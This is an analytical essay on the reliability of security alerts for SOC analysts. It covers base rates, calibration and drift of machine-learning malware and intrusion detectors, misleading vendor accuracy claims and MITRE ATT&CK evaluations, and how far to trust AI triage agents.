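The base rate depends on what one counts as an event. A single intrusion may involve thousands of data packets, a few dozen connections, ten log records and one machine. The number of alerts also depends partly on how they are counted. The monitor at the supercomputing center summarized each scan in one alert, however many machines the attacker had tried. When Yang and colleagues used connection logs to list the targets separately, 14.4 million alerts became 49.5 million. At Sophos, the 161,886 alerts that analysts considered worth investigating belonged to 30,194 investigations.

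One could object that Axelsson's base rate is tiny because it counts log records, while an analyst wants to know whether a machine is under attack. If Axelsson's site had 50 machines and the two daily intrusions hit different ones, the base rate per machine per day would be 4%, which is 2,000 times the rate per log record.

Precision hardly improves, though, because the false positive rate also rises. If the 100 false alarms fall at random across the 50 machines, about 86% of the healthy machines will have at least one during the day. The analyst then has about 43 suspect machines, two of which are under attack, so precision has risen from 2% to less than 5%.

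Grouping alerts by machine helps much more when the false ones come from only a few machines. If all 100 false alerts came from five badly configured machines, the analyst would have seven suspects, two of them true positives, for a precision of 29%.

### Filtering before the analyst looks

A SOC can also raise the base rate by filtering alerts before analysts see them. The precision of one stage becomes the base rate of the next. If 2% of a detector's alerts are real and a second tool is ten times as likely to flag a real alert as a false one, 17% of the alerts flagged by both will be real. This assumes that the two tools make different mistakes. If the same software update causes false alerts in both, the second tool adds little.

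Sophos used a machine-learning model trained on analysts' past decisions as one such filter. The model closed 728,834 of the 1.2 million alerts. Analysts investigated 34% of the remaining 474,034, compared with 13% of the whole set. Turcotte and colleagues put the model's false negative rate in live use at 1.36%, where a false negative is an alert it closed that deserved investigation. Two of the three researchers worked for Sophos, so they had some interest in a good result.

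Filters do not have to use machine learning. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) ranked alerts with simple statistics, such as how many different rules had fired on the same machine within an hour. In their hardest test, a simulated company network, only 44 of 9,186 alerts were real, and 43 of those ranked in the top tenth. If an analyst read only that tenth, nearly 5% of the alerts they read would be real, about ten times the original share, and they would miss one real alert. Uetz and colleagues also mention a SOC that reported a rise in the share of real alerts from 7% to 33% after adopting a similar method, but they treat this as an anecdote.

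Axelsson's argument applies only in a limited way to an analyst's queue, because the alerts there have already been filtered. If a third of the alerts in a queue have turned out to be real, a third is the right starting estimate of the chance that the next one is real. An analyst who lowers that estimate because attacks are rare counts the base rate twice, since the queue's record already reflects it.

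### Rules, people and models

By Bayes' theorem, a detector's precision depends on its detection rate, its false positive rate and the base rate of attacks, however it was built. A hand-written rule with a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 has the same precision as a machine-learning model with those rates on the same events. The two largest collections of alerts described above, from the supercomputing center and the commercial SOC, came from written rules. Base rates therefore give analysts no reason to trust rules more than models.

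The same arithmetic applies to an analyst's own judgment. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test for AI agents that investigate incidents, estimates that experienced analysts recognize 85–90% of real attacks and correctly reject 70–80% of false alarms. If so, an analyst's verdict of "malicious" has a likelihood ratio of only about 3 to 4.5, which would raise an alert's chance of being real from 2% to between 5% and 8%.

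Some rules have very low false positive rates because they look for something narrow, such as a connection to a known attacker address. Teuwen and colleagues found that these rules contributed most to detecting incidents. Rules that matched a more general feature of malicious behavior, to catch more variants, created significantly more unnecessary work. Machine-learning models also generalize, which lets them catch attacks that a narrow rule would miss but may make them less precise. Any loss of precision has to be measured for each tool. In Axelsson's comparison, the best signature detector came close to his target, but so did two programs that had learned from recorded system activity.

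Analysts have a more specific reason to doubt anomaly detectors, which flag unusual events rather than malicious ones. A detector that flags a harmless event may be right that the event was unusual. If its threshold selects the most unusual event in every thousand, it will raise about 100 alerts a day at Axelsson's site even when nobody is attacking. A better model of normal behavior would identify unusual events more accurately, but those events would not necessarily be more likely to be attacks.

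An anomaly detector estimates how probable an event is in normal use but not how probable it is during an attack, so it gives only one of the two probabilities in a likelihood ratio. An administrator's 3 a.m. login to repair a server is rare but legitimate, while an attacker with a stolen password may choose to log in at 10 a.m., when logins are common. A model trained on labelled attacks estimates both probabilities, at least for the kinds of attack in its training data.

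Uetz and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that rarity alone is a poor guide to which alerts are real attacks. They ranked alerts by how rare each type was, and across eight sets of alerts this did no better than chance overall. The ranking was almost perfect on one set and almost exactly backwards on another, where the attack produced dense bursts of alerts. The evidence is indirect because they ranked alerts from written rules, whereas an anomaly detector works on raw activity. Yang and colleagues had more success with rare combinations of alerts on the same machine. All three attacks they examined stood out this way, but three attacks are too few to show how many harmless machines an analyst would also have to check.

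Axelsson conceded that his calculation may be unfair to anomaly detectors looking for stolen accounts, since an impostor could leave traces in far more than ten records. It then makes sense to judge a whole day's use of an account at once. Suppose a detector watches 24 accounts, always catches an impostor and wrongly flags 1% of normal days. About 81% of its alerts will be true if an impostor uses one of the accounts every day, but only about 1% will be true if that happens one day a year.

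## Drift and confidence scores that lose their meaning

Axelsson's formula treats a tool's detection rate and false positive rate as fixed. In practice both change as attackers and ordinary users change their behavior, and a confidence score that was accurate when the developers tested the model can become badly wrong. This gives analysts a second reason to distrust machine-learning detections. Written rules also become outdated, but they don't usually come with a probability that an analyst might accept without question.

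### What a score means and how to check it

A model computes its score from measurements of an event, such as the number of bytes in a connection or the permissions an app requests. Logistic regression multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. A random forest averages the votes of several hundred decision trees. In training, the weights or trees are fitted so that the scores match labelled examples as closely as possible. At best, then, a score of 0.9 means that about nine in ten similar training examples were malicious.

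To find out whether a model's scores are calibrated, developers run it on labelled examples it has not seen before and sort the results into bins by score. A *reliability diagram* plots the average score in each bin against the share of events in the bin that were really malicious. If the model is well calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of events in each bin:

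ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |m_b − s_b|

Here n_b is the number of events in bin b, N is the total number of events, m_b is the share of the bin's events that are malicious and s_b is their average score. (Many papers instead compare the model's confidence in its label with the share of labels that are right.) Suppose a model scores 1,000 events as follows:

| Average score | Events | Really malicious | Gap |
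|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 800 | 40 (5%) | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 30 (30%) | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 60 (60%) | 0.3 |

The ECE is 0.8 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.05, an average error of five points. But analysts mostly see the events in the bottom row, where the score is 30 points too high. When attacks are rare, the harmless events dominate the average, so a low ECE is weak evidence that the alerts' scores are accurate. *TCUQ* (2025) also notes that ECE depends on the number and placement of the bins and does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

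Developers can correct a miscalibrated model without retraining it by using labelled examples to fit a curve that converts each raw score into the frequency of attacks at that score. Chowdhury and Tanvir did this for both of their models, using an S-shaped curve for one (Platt scaling) and a rising step function for the other (isotonic regression). Neither curve puts a lower-scoring alert above a higher-scoring one, so recalibration can't help a model tell attacks from harmless events.

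For example, *VX-One* (Santillana, 2026) reports that an anomaly detector called Kitsune had an ECE of only 0.037 after recalibration, but scored a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless connection only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That percentage is the AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks events, regardless of the scores' actual values.

### A changed base rate

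Calibration can fail when attacks are rarer than in the training data, even if attacks and normal activity look the same as they did there. Suppose developers calibrate a model on data that is half malicious, and 90 of every 1,000 malicious events and 10 of every 1,000 harmless ones score about 0.9. Of every 100 events with that score, 90 are malicious, so the score is accurate. A customer then runs the model on a network where 1 event in 100 is malicious. For every 1,000 malicious events there are now 99,000 harmless ones, of which 990 score about 0.9. Of the 1,080 events with that score, only 90 are malicious, or about 8%.

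By Bayes' theorem, the corrected odds of an attack are the odds implied by the score, multiplied by the odds of an attack in the field and divided by the odds of an attack in the training data. Here that is 9 × (1/99) ÷ 1, or odds of 1 to 11.

Training data with this many attacks is common. When Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) collected over a million Android apps for *LAMDA*, they aimed for equal numbers of malicious and benign apps, partly so that models would learn from a wide range of malware. Santillana's counts imply that attacks make up 55% of the test connections in UNSW-NB15, the public dataset that Chowdhury and Tanvir also used.

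The difference matters for any cut-off based on costs. Chowdhury and Tanvir's threshold of 0.0909 is correct if the score is the true probability. If a model is calibrated on data that is 55% attacks and then used where only 1% of connections are attacks, an event that scores 0.0909 has only a 0.08% chance of being an attack. An event would need to score about 0.92 to have a 9.09% chance.

Even so, a changed base rate is the less harmful of the two failures. The order of the alerts stays the same, so a team that uses the scores only to decide what to read first loses nothing. The score also still raised the chance of an attack from 1% to 8%, which is above the 4.8% at which isolating a machine became better than closing the alert in the earlier example. An analyst who believed the 0.9 and isolated the machine would have badly overestimated the probability but still made a better choice than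 one who dismissed the alert.

The correction requires an estimate of the current base rate, which can change quickly. In CIC-IDS2017, a public dataset of five days of traffic with staged attacks, 0.5% of Thursday's connections were attacks, compared with 41% of Friday's. The attack rate on real networks rarely changes this much in a day, but the example shows that scores can become too low as well as too high.

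### Drift in attacks and normal activity

The second failure is more serious because the detector's own error rates change. Suppose 1 event in 1,000 is malicious, and a new model detects 90% of malicious events and flags 0.1% of harmless ones. In a million events, it raises about 900 true alerts and 1,000 false ones, for a precision of 47%. A year later, attackers have changed their tools and the company has installed new software. The model now detects 70% of malicious events and flags 0.3% of harmless ones, so it raises about 700 true alerts and 3,000 false ones, and its precision has fallen to 19%.

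The analyst can't see this on screen, because the alerts look the same and may carry the same scores. The daily number of alerts has nearly doubled, but that can happen for many reasons. Most of the fall in precision comes from the increase in false positives, since the drop in detection alone would have reduced precision only to 41%. But the drop in detection has also tripled the number of missed attacks, from 100 to 300, which precision doesn't count.

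In the longest study of drift in malware detection, the damage was mostly missed malware, which is less visible than false alarms. Haque and colleagues trained four standard models on Android apps from 2013 and 2014 and tested them, without retraining, on apps up to 2025. The best model's *F1 score* (the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, which is 100% for a perfect detector) fell from 97% on apps from the training years to 59% on apps from 2016 and 2017, and averaged 47% from 2018 to 2025. The share of malware it missed rose from under 2% to 64%, while its false positive rate fell from 2.7% to 1.3%.

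The model's alerts were therefore nearly as informative in later years as when it was new. At these rates, a "malicious" verdict multiplied the odds of malware by about 37 at first and by about 28 later. A "benign" verdict divided the odds by more than 50 at first but only by about 1.5 later, so the model's age gave analysts much more reason to doubt its benign verdicts than its alerts.

On an older collection, APIGraph, the same type of model missed 22% of the malware at first and 45% later. Its false positive rate also rose, from 0.33% to 0.61%, so its alerts lost more of their reliability than on the newer collection. Drift can therefore make either malicious or benign verdicts less reliable, though missed malware was the larger problem in both collections.

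### Testing in time order

Many published tests could not have revealed any of this. Researchers commonly used cross-validation, which shuffles all the examples, trains on most of them and tests on the rest. Malware comes in families of near-copies, so the training set usually contains relatives of the test examples, including some that did not yet exist when those examples appeared.

*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured how much this inflated the results. The team re-tested two well-known classifiers on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about a tenth of them malicious. Drebin had an F1 score of 0.91 in cross-validation, but 0.58 when trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the following two years. The other classifier, MaMaDroid, fell from 0.83 to 0.32. The paper that introduced MaMaDroid had reported up to 0.99, from a test in which 86% of the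 apps were malicious. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore set three conditions for a fair test: all training examples must predate the test examples, malicious and benign examples must come from the same period, and the test must contain a realistic share of malware.

Arp and colleagues extended the criticism to the rest of the field in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2022). In *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025), Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues argue that following all this advice is still not enough. They compared two collections of Android apps that both met the three conditions and followed Arp's recommendations. Five classifiers all scored higher on one collection than the other over the same years, 2014 to 2018.

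The collections differed in ways that seem minor. One required at least 15 antivirus programs to flag an app before counting it as malware, which probably left out the harder cases, and the other required four. The apps came from different markets and were dated differently. Chow and colleagues also warn that a single split into training and test periods may give a lucky result. A published rate of decline therefore depends on both the model and the collection, so a SOC can't assume its own tool will decline at the same rate.

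Evidence from working SOCs is even scarcer. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of AI for screening alerts and found comparatively little evidence that the systems stay effective as real conditions change. They recommend that tests of alert filters divide the data by date and report how performance declines.

### Losing accuracy and losing calibration

Santillana's tests show why it matters whether a model has lost its calibration or its ability to rank events. Santillana trained several detectors on CIC-IDS2017 traffic, including a small neural network called VX-One. When all five days were shuffled together, the models trained on labelled attacks ranked events almost perfectly and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.001 or less. When they were trained on Monday to Thursday and tested on Friday, their ECE was 0.39 to 0.45. Their ranking also got worse, but the decline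 varied more between models. AUROC fell to 0.73 for VX-One and to 0.64 for boosted trees, a standard method.

The Friday traffic came in two blocks. The first block contained attacks that flood a server with requests, and VX-One had trained on similar attacks from earlier in the week. It still ranked this traffic almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99, but its scores did not match the actual probability of an attack. A correction curve fitted on the earlier days cut its *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the score and the truth, from 0.125 to 0.056.

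The second block contained port scans, in which an attacker probes a machine for open services, and the training data had none. VX-One's AUROC was 0.56, barely better than guessing, and its Brier score was 0.539. Recalibration with labels from the first block only improved the Brier score to 0.504. Assigning every connection a 55.5% chance of attack, the true share of attacks in the block, would have scored 0.247. An analyst looking at the scores could not have distinguished the first block, where they were useful but badly calibrated, from the second, where they were confident but almost uninformative.

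Santillana's example is extreme, because a port scan is hard to recognize from any single connection and the attacks came in large waves. Scores held up much better on EMBER2024, a collection of malicious and harmless files. Santillana used the model's scores to give each file a set of possible labels that should contain the right one 90% of the time. Over twelve weeks of later files, the sets contained the right label for between 89.5% and 93.5% of files each week. For a separate group of difficult malware, almost all from unknown families, they did so only 27% of the time. So the model's scores remained reliable for months on ordinary files, but not on the malware analysts would most want help with.

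Even when a score is not a true probability, analysts could still use low confidence to choose which verdicts to re-check. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, tested this with a framework called AURORA. They ran ten classifiers on 30 months of Android apps, up to December 2024, and retrained each one monthly. Some classifiers offer more than one way to compute confidence, so they tested sixteen confidence measures.

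Each month, the 400 verdicts with the lowest confidence contained an average of 17% to 31% of a classifier's mistakes, depending on how confidence was measured. Picking 400 verdicts at random would have found about 12%. Low confidence is a useful signal, but someone who re-checked only those 400 would have missed at least two-thirds of the mistakes. By one measure, the 1% of verdicts with the highest confidence were wrong more often than verdicts overall (17% compared with about 8%).

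Confidence scores can also become less informative while a model's F1 score improves, so a team that tracks only F1 can miss the problem. On an older collection, one neural network's F1 score rose by 1.8 points a month. Over the same period, the chance that a wrong verdict had lower confidence than a right one fell from 76% to 46%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

### What the remedies achieve and what they cost

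Developers have four main responses to drift: retraining, recalibration, monitoring and letting the model abstain. If these worked well and required few resources, analysts would have little reason to worry about drift.

Retraining helps most, and the first few labels help more than later ones. Pendlebury and colleagues updated Drebin every month with the apps about which it was least certain. An earlier estimate they cite is that an average company can label 80 apps a day by hand, which gives a rough idea of the cost over the two years:

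| Apps labelled | Days of labelling | Average monthly F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.58 |
| 709 | 9 | 0.71 |
| 3,589 | 45 | 0.78 |
| 7,189 | 90 | 0.80 |
| 71,988 (all) | 900 | 0.82 |

Nine days of work recovers more than half of what retraining on everything would, but even labelling every app did not restore the 0.91 from cross-validation.

Newer malware seems harder to keep up with. Herzog and colleagues gave their classifiers 400 new labels a month, about five days' work at the same pace, and every one still lost between 0.8 and 1.6 points of F1 per month. The best classifier averaged an F1 of 43.5%, or 33% with only 50 labels a month. The five methods they also ran on three older collections declined slightly on one and held steady or improved on the other two. Their simulation made the generous assumption that every label was correct and available immediately.

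Retraining does not necessarily fix the scores. Santillana continued training VX-One with labels from the first Friday block, and its AUROC on the port scans rose from 0.56 to 0.84, but the calibration error did not improve. Too much retraining made the ranking worse again, and after four passes over that block the AUROC had fallen to 0.76.

Recalibration takes less work than retraining but only works if the model still ranks events well. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) reports a favorable case from lending, where the mismatch looked like a changed base rate and recalibration removed 64% to 93% of the calibration error. But the correction used labels from the period it was predicting, which a lender or a SOC would not have in time. Standard methods for estimating the new base rate from the scores alone assume that no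 new kind of attack has appeared. Santillana found that, because of this assumption, they put the share of attacks among the port-scan traffic at 4% or less when it was 55.5%.

A calibration method that needs fewer labels would help. *Robust Semi-Supervised Temporal Intrusion Detection for Adversarial Cloud Networks* (2026) reports that an intrusion detector that learns from both labelled and unlabelled traffic had a lower calibration error under drift than comparable detectors.

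Teams monitor a model to learn when to retrain or recalibrate it. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) describes one monitor that tracks the model's average uncertainty and another that recalculates the expected calibration error as labels arrive. The first needs no labels, but it can miss errors that the model makes with high confidence. When Santillana left one family of attacks at a time out of the CIC-IDS2017 training data, the model's typical confidence on the missing family was 99.9% or more in five of seven cases, so its average uncertainty would barely have changed. The second monitor would catch such errors, but only after someone had found and labelled the attacks.

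Another approach is to train a second model to distinguish old data from new. If it can, the data have changed, but the change may not matter. Santillana detected drift this way in each of the twelve weeks of EMBER2024 files in which the scores stayed reliable. The second model may also miss drift.

A model can abstain when its confidence is low and leave the decision to a person. When Pendlebury and colleagues let Drebin set aside uncertain cases, its F1 score on the remaining apps rose from 0.58 to 0.72. But it set aside 10,283 apps, which would take about 129 days to check at 80 a day. Labelling 709 apps for retraining raised the score nearly as much.

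In the tests by Herzog and colleagues, abstaining on low-confidence apps lowered the F1 score on the remaining apps for nine of the sixteen confidence measures, because it removed correct detections faster than mistakes. An analyst would review the removed apps and could confirm those detections, so losing them is less harmful than the model's confident mistakes, which nobody would review.

Abstention is also least dependable against new attacks, where analysts need it most. On UNSW-NB15, Santillana could set VX-One to abstain on 97% of connections from attack families it had not trained on. On CIC-IDS2017, the same setting made VX-One abstain on only 18%, and it classified nearly all the rest as normal. Retraining with examples of the new family raised abstention on UNSW-NB15 but not on CIC-IDS2017, although it greatly improved detection there. Developers can also add an "unknown" category.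 On EMBER2024, this caught 85% of the files from a malware family that had mutated, but it made the model less accurate at naming the families it did know.

### How much to discount an aging model

Analysts should discount confidence scores more as time passes since the model's last retraining and after visible changes, such as a new office, a large software installation, a new type of attack in the news or a sudden rise in alerts. These results don't support a fixed discount, such as reading every 90% as 60%. That would be too harsh on a model that the vendor retrained last month and the team has checked since, and far too lenient on VX-One's scores during the port scans.

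Visible change probably deserves more weight than a model's age. VX-One failed within a week of traffic when a new attack appeared, while the EMBER2024 scores lasted for months. The model that Haque and colleagues trained on apps from 2013 and 2014 did badly in 2017 and 2018, better from 2019 to 2022 and badly again in 2024, rather than declining steadily. Age is still a sensible guide when a team knows nothing else, because the longer a model goes without retraining, the more likely it is that something new has appeared.

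A SOC can often count how many recent alerts were real instead of guessing whether drift has reduced precision. In the worked example, precision fell from 47% to 19%, so about 24 of the last 50 alerts that analysts checked should be real before the drift and about 9 after it. Fifty alerts are therefore enough to notice a change of this size. Analysts check alerts anyway, so this adds almost no work beyond keeping a record. If about 24 in 50 are still real, analysts have little reason to distrust the tool's alerts because of drift, however old the tool is.

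The same method doesn't work for "benign" verdicts. In that example, about 1 in 10,000 of the events the tool didn't flag was malicious before the drift, and about 1 in 3,300 afterwards, so a team would have to examine thousands of them to find a single miss. It could stage its own attacks to see whether the tool catches them, but this would only test for attacks the team had thought of. A lack of alerts from an old model therefore deserves more suspicion than its alerts do, and after a large network change it may be worth searching for attacks the model has missed.

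Drift of this size also does not justify dismissing alerts. A precision of 19% is still far above the 0.02% at which a $20 check became worthwhile with $100,000 at stake, and above the 4.8% at which isolating a machine became better than closing the alert. An analyst who learns that the tool has drifted this badly should expect more checks to find nothing, but should keep making them.

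## Vendor claims and how far to believe them

Analysts usually get a machine-learning tool's accuracy figure from the company that sells it. This is another reason for distrust, even when the seller is honest, because a true figure from a favorable test can be a poor guide to the tool's alerts in a particular SOC. Independent testers have reported much lower detection rates than sellers advertise, but they have also found that an oversold product can still be useful.

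### How a true figure misleads

The simplest way to mislead is to quote precision or accuracy without the base rate. Bridges, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *AI ATAC 1*, tested eight commercial malware detectors for the US Navy on 100,000 files, half of them malicious, and found near-perfect precision in all eight. But to estimate costs, they assumed that a computer receives 50,000 files a year, of which only 1.16% are malware. At that base rate, two tools that looked almost identical in the test turn out to be very different:

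| | Tool 1 | Tool 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision in the test (50% malware) | 99.1% | 99.9% |
| Detection rate | 44.8% | 50.6% |
| False positive rate | 0.39% | 0.07% |
| True alerts per year | 260 | 294 |
| False alerts per year | 193 | 33 |
| Precision at 1.16% malware | 57% | 90% |

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is even less informative. A seller could truthfully advertise Tool 1 as 99% accurate over the year, even though it would miss more than half of the malware. A program that called every file harmless would be almost as accurate, at 98.8%.

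A seller can also inflate a model's results by testing it on samples that resemble its training data, a flaw found in academic work too. About 98% of the malware in the Navy test was already public, so vendors could have trained on it or written signatures for it. The six machine-learning tools caught 60% to 94% of the public malware, but only 28% to 60% of about 1,000 malicious programs that had never circulated. The two signature-based tools caught 68% and 77% of the public malware and about 4% of the new programs. A test with only public malware would have ranked the better signature tool above two of the machine-learning tools, even though all six caught far more of the new malware.

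Detection rates also depend on the threshold. Any detector can catch every attack by flagging everything, so its detection rate means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold. William Booth, who ran MITRE's product tests, said in CyberScoop's *Latest round of MITRE ATT&CK evaluations put cybersecurity products through rigors* that some vendors detected 100% of the attacks but had a false positive rate of 90%. If Booth meant the share of harmless activity they flagged, an alert from such a product has a likelihood ratio of 1.1 and is almost worthless.

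Vendors have a reason to set thresholds low, since customers may blame them more for missing an attack than for wasting an analyst's time. Help Net Security's *Why cyber tools fail SOC teams* reports a survey by Vectra AI, which sells detection tools. In the survey, 60% of SOC practitioners said vendors flood them with pointless alerts to avoid responsibility for a breach. But 71% wanted vendors to take more responsibility for failing to stop breaches, which might well lead vendors to send more alerts.

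Finally, a seller can count detections that no analyst would have noticed. In MITRE's ATT&CK Evaluations, testers imitate known attackers on machines that a vendor's product is monitoring. The lowest level of detection is *telemetry*, meaning the product recorded an event without judging it malicious. Telemetry helps an analyst who is already investigating, but it doesn't raise an alert.

CrowdStrike, a large security vendor, claimed 100% detection coverage of the 20 steps in one of these evaluations. Shen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation*, point out that the 20 steps contained 174 substeps. CrowdStrike's product missed 22 of them, recorded 88 without raising an alarm, and raised an alarm for the other 64, or 37% of the total. The claim of 100% could still be true if recording any part of a step counts as detecting the whole step.

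### What independent testers found

An earlier study from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which also led the Navy test, began when an organization wanted help evaluating malware detectors. *Beyond the Hype* (Bridges, Oesch and colleagues, 2020) tested four leading products on 2,554 malicious and 982 harmless files. Two ran on individual computers, one using signatures and the other machine learning. The other two used machine learning to inspect files in network traffic.

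The four products each detected between 34% and 55% of the malware, and 37% of it got past all of them. The signature-based product detected 3.5% of new malicious programs, while the other three detected 40% to 55%. None of the four detected any of the 199 polyglots, files that work as two types at once, such as an image that is also a Java program.

The machine-learning product for individual computers caught 86% of ordinary 32-bit Windows malware but none of the malicious Office, PDF or Java files. A seller could truthfully advertise the 86% figure, although the product caught only 34% of the malware overall.

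Bridges and colleagues call the precision of all four near-perfect, but precision again depends on the mix of files. Judging by its rates, one of the network products flagged about 63 of the 200 harmless 32-bit programs. The researchers deliberately included harmless utilities that are easy to mistake for malware, so the product would probably do better on typical files.

Commercial testing companies reported much higher detection rates. In April 2022, for example, AV-TEST gave 17 of 20 products a perfect score and put the industry's average detection rate for new malware at 99.8%. Bridges and colleagues suspect that such tests are so easy that they can't distinguish good products from bad ones.

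The Oak Ridge tests may have underrated some products. The researchers allowed no internet connection, which ruled out products that consult the vendor's servers. In the Navy test, they also made little effort to make sure the malware ran properly, although some detectors look for malicious behavior. The detection rates are therefore not a reliable estimate of what customers experienced, and the products have since changed.

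The Oak Ridge researchers also had to keep the products anonymous, under the vendors' licenses in the first test and the competition's terms in the second. The results give buyers reason to doubt claims of near-perfect detection but don't show them which product to buy.

The British company SE Labs will name the products in a newer test. It began testing in July 2026 for a program called PIVOT, according to *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026). SE Labs staff imitate known attackers and record whether each product merely noticed an attack, stopped it before it did much harm, or noticed it but let the attacker go further. CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Sophos, Fortinet and Broadcom are taking part. Analysts from Gartner and Forrester, two firms that sell research on technology products, will check the evidence before SE Labs publishes the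 results in January 2027.

### MITRE's evaluations as advertising

MITRE Engenuity's *Articulate Your Capabilities with ATT&CK Evaluations* explains that the evaluations are not a competitive analysis and have no scores, rankings or ratings. MITRE (2025) repeated that they do not rank vendors when it released its latest results on December 10, 2025. On the same day, CrowdStrike (2025) announced "perfect scores", with 100% detection, 100% protection and no false positives.

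Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* reports that MITRE ran two detection scenarios and planned seven protection tests, which measured whether products blocked an attack. One of the seven contained only harmless activity. MITRE dropped another, in which an attacker tampered with the settings that let login systems trust each other, because the tampering was hard to distinguish from legitimate administration. The claim of "100% protection" therefore refers to five simulated attacks, and the evaluation left out a kind of attack with which analysts may most need help.

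Three vendors, Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos, blocked something in the harmless test. CrowdStrike did not, which is to its credit, but one such test can't establish a low false positive rate, and neither could the Uber detector's clean benchmark result. CrowdStrike's product also raised only a handful of alerts in each detection scenario, while those of Sophos and Trend Micro raised hundreds, a difference that matters more to an analyst than the 100% figure.

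The previous year's results varied even more. Forrester found that one vendor's product raised over a million alerts in three scenarios, and that the number of high-severity and critical alerts ranged from under 10 to over 5,000. Forrester warned in *Don't Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* that vendors reach 100% by showing only favorable results or by using settings unrealistic in normal use. Vendors also had a day to change their configurations and repeat the detection tests. Forrester sells its own analysis of the results, so it gains if buyers find them hard to interpret.

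Some critics have a more direct interest. In *Beware misleading claims about the 2024 MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, Cynet accuses other vendors of cherry-picking and of advertising 100% scores without context. Yet Cynet advertises itself as the only vendor in that round with 100% protection and 100% detection visibility without false positives or configuration changes. The accusation may be fair, but Cynet is no more neutral than the companies it criticizes.

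Several large vendors have stopped taking part in MITRE's evaluations. The number of participants fell from about 30 in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Microsoft withdrew in June 2025, and SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks followed in September. All three said they wanted to concentrate on their products. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025), MITRE's chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, conceded that the test may have become too hard. A manager at another vendor pointed out that MITRE had started counting alerts in 2024. A CrowdStrike engineering director called the evaluations "vendor theater" three months before the company announced its perfect scores.

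Withdrawing from an evaluation is weak evidence that a product is bad. Palo Alto Networks claimed 100% detection at the most detailed level in the two evaluations before it withdrew, and it has since joined PIVOT. But because participation is voluntary, vendors that expect poor results can stay out, so the published results may make the market look better than it is.

### AI triage agents

Vendors' claims about language-model agents that triage alerts are harder to assess because the products are new. Gartner's 2026 "hype cycle" for security operations, which charts how expectations of new technologies rise and fall, places these agents at the Peak of Inflated Expectations. The placement is a judgment about publicity and demand and doesn't measure how often the agents are right. An analyst could conclude from it that vendors' claims deserve extra scrutiny, but not that an agent's verdict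 on a given alert is wrong.

Sellers have used the warning in their marketing. Help Net Security's *Gartner* (2026) is a sponsored article by a product manager at Prophet Security, which sells such an agent. Its headline says that 70% of SOCs will pilot AI agents but only 15% will see results. Gartner actually forecast that 70% of large SOCs will run pilots by 2028, but only 15% will achieve measurable improvements "without structured evaluation". The headline omits that condition, which matters because Prophet also offers a guide to evaluating agents. According to SC Media's *Guide helps organizations evaluate AI in security operations centers* (2026), the guide tells buyers to check whether an agent's verdicts are reliable in their own environment, which is good advice even from a seller.

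Dropzone AI's *Our Take on the 2026 Gartner® Hype Cycle for Security Operations* similarly repeats Gartner's warnings about "AI/agent washing" and its advice to verify claims before paying a premium. Dropzone sells an agent too, and mentions that Gartner named it as a sample vendor.

Many of the advertised benefits concern speed. In Prophet's own survey, 72% of teams using AI reported that it had cut investigation time by at least 25%. But an agent that closed every alert immediately would cut investigation time by nearly 100%, so speed is valuable only if the verdicts are good enough. Their quality varies widely. The ordinary designs that Tsegai and colleagues tested missed 40% to 70% of attack alerts. A vendor can also measure accuracy directly, as Microsoft did in a trial of its own agent.

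The same survey contains a better argument for the agents. Respondents said 28% of their alerts are never investigated, and about 60% said an alert they had missed or never investigated turned out to matter. If these figures are right, even a mediocre agent could help by examining alerts that would otherwise go unread. It could also do harm by closing alerts an analyst would have read, so its value depends partly on which alerts the SOC gives it.

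### How much to discount a claim

A claim is informative only if a seller would be less likely to make it when it is false. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that a product's precision on the local network will be 90%, and a 70% chance that it will be 40%. If 95% of sellers with the better product and 90% of those with the worse one would advertise "industry-leading accuracy", the claim has a likelihood ratio of 1.06. It should raise the analyst's probability that the product is the better one from 30% to 31%.

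Now suppose the analyst checks ten alerts and finds that four are real. This result is about 1,800 times as probable if precision is 40% as if it is 90%, so the chance that the product has 90% precision falls below 0.1%. The calculation assumes that the alerts are unrelated and that precision is either 40% or 90%, though a real product could have some other precision. But even a few local checks can be far more informative than a claim that every seller would make.

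Some claims deserve more weight because they would hurt the vendor if they were false. One example is a false positive rate at a stated threshold on data the customer can examine, especially if the contract lets the customer leave when the product does worse. An admission that a product can't scan PDF files is also credible, since it may lose the vendor business. Failing to publish a false positive rate is mildly suspicious if most other vendors publish one, but if none do, the omission isn't evidence about any particular product.

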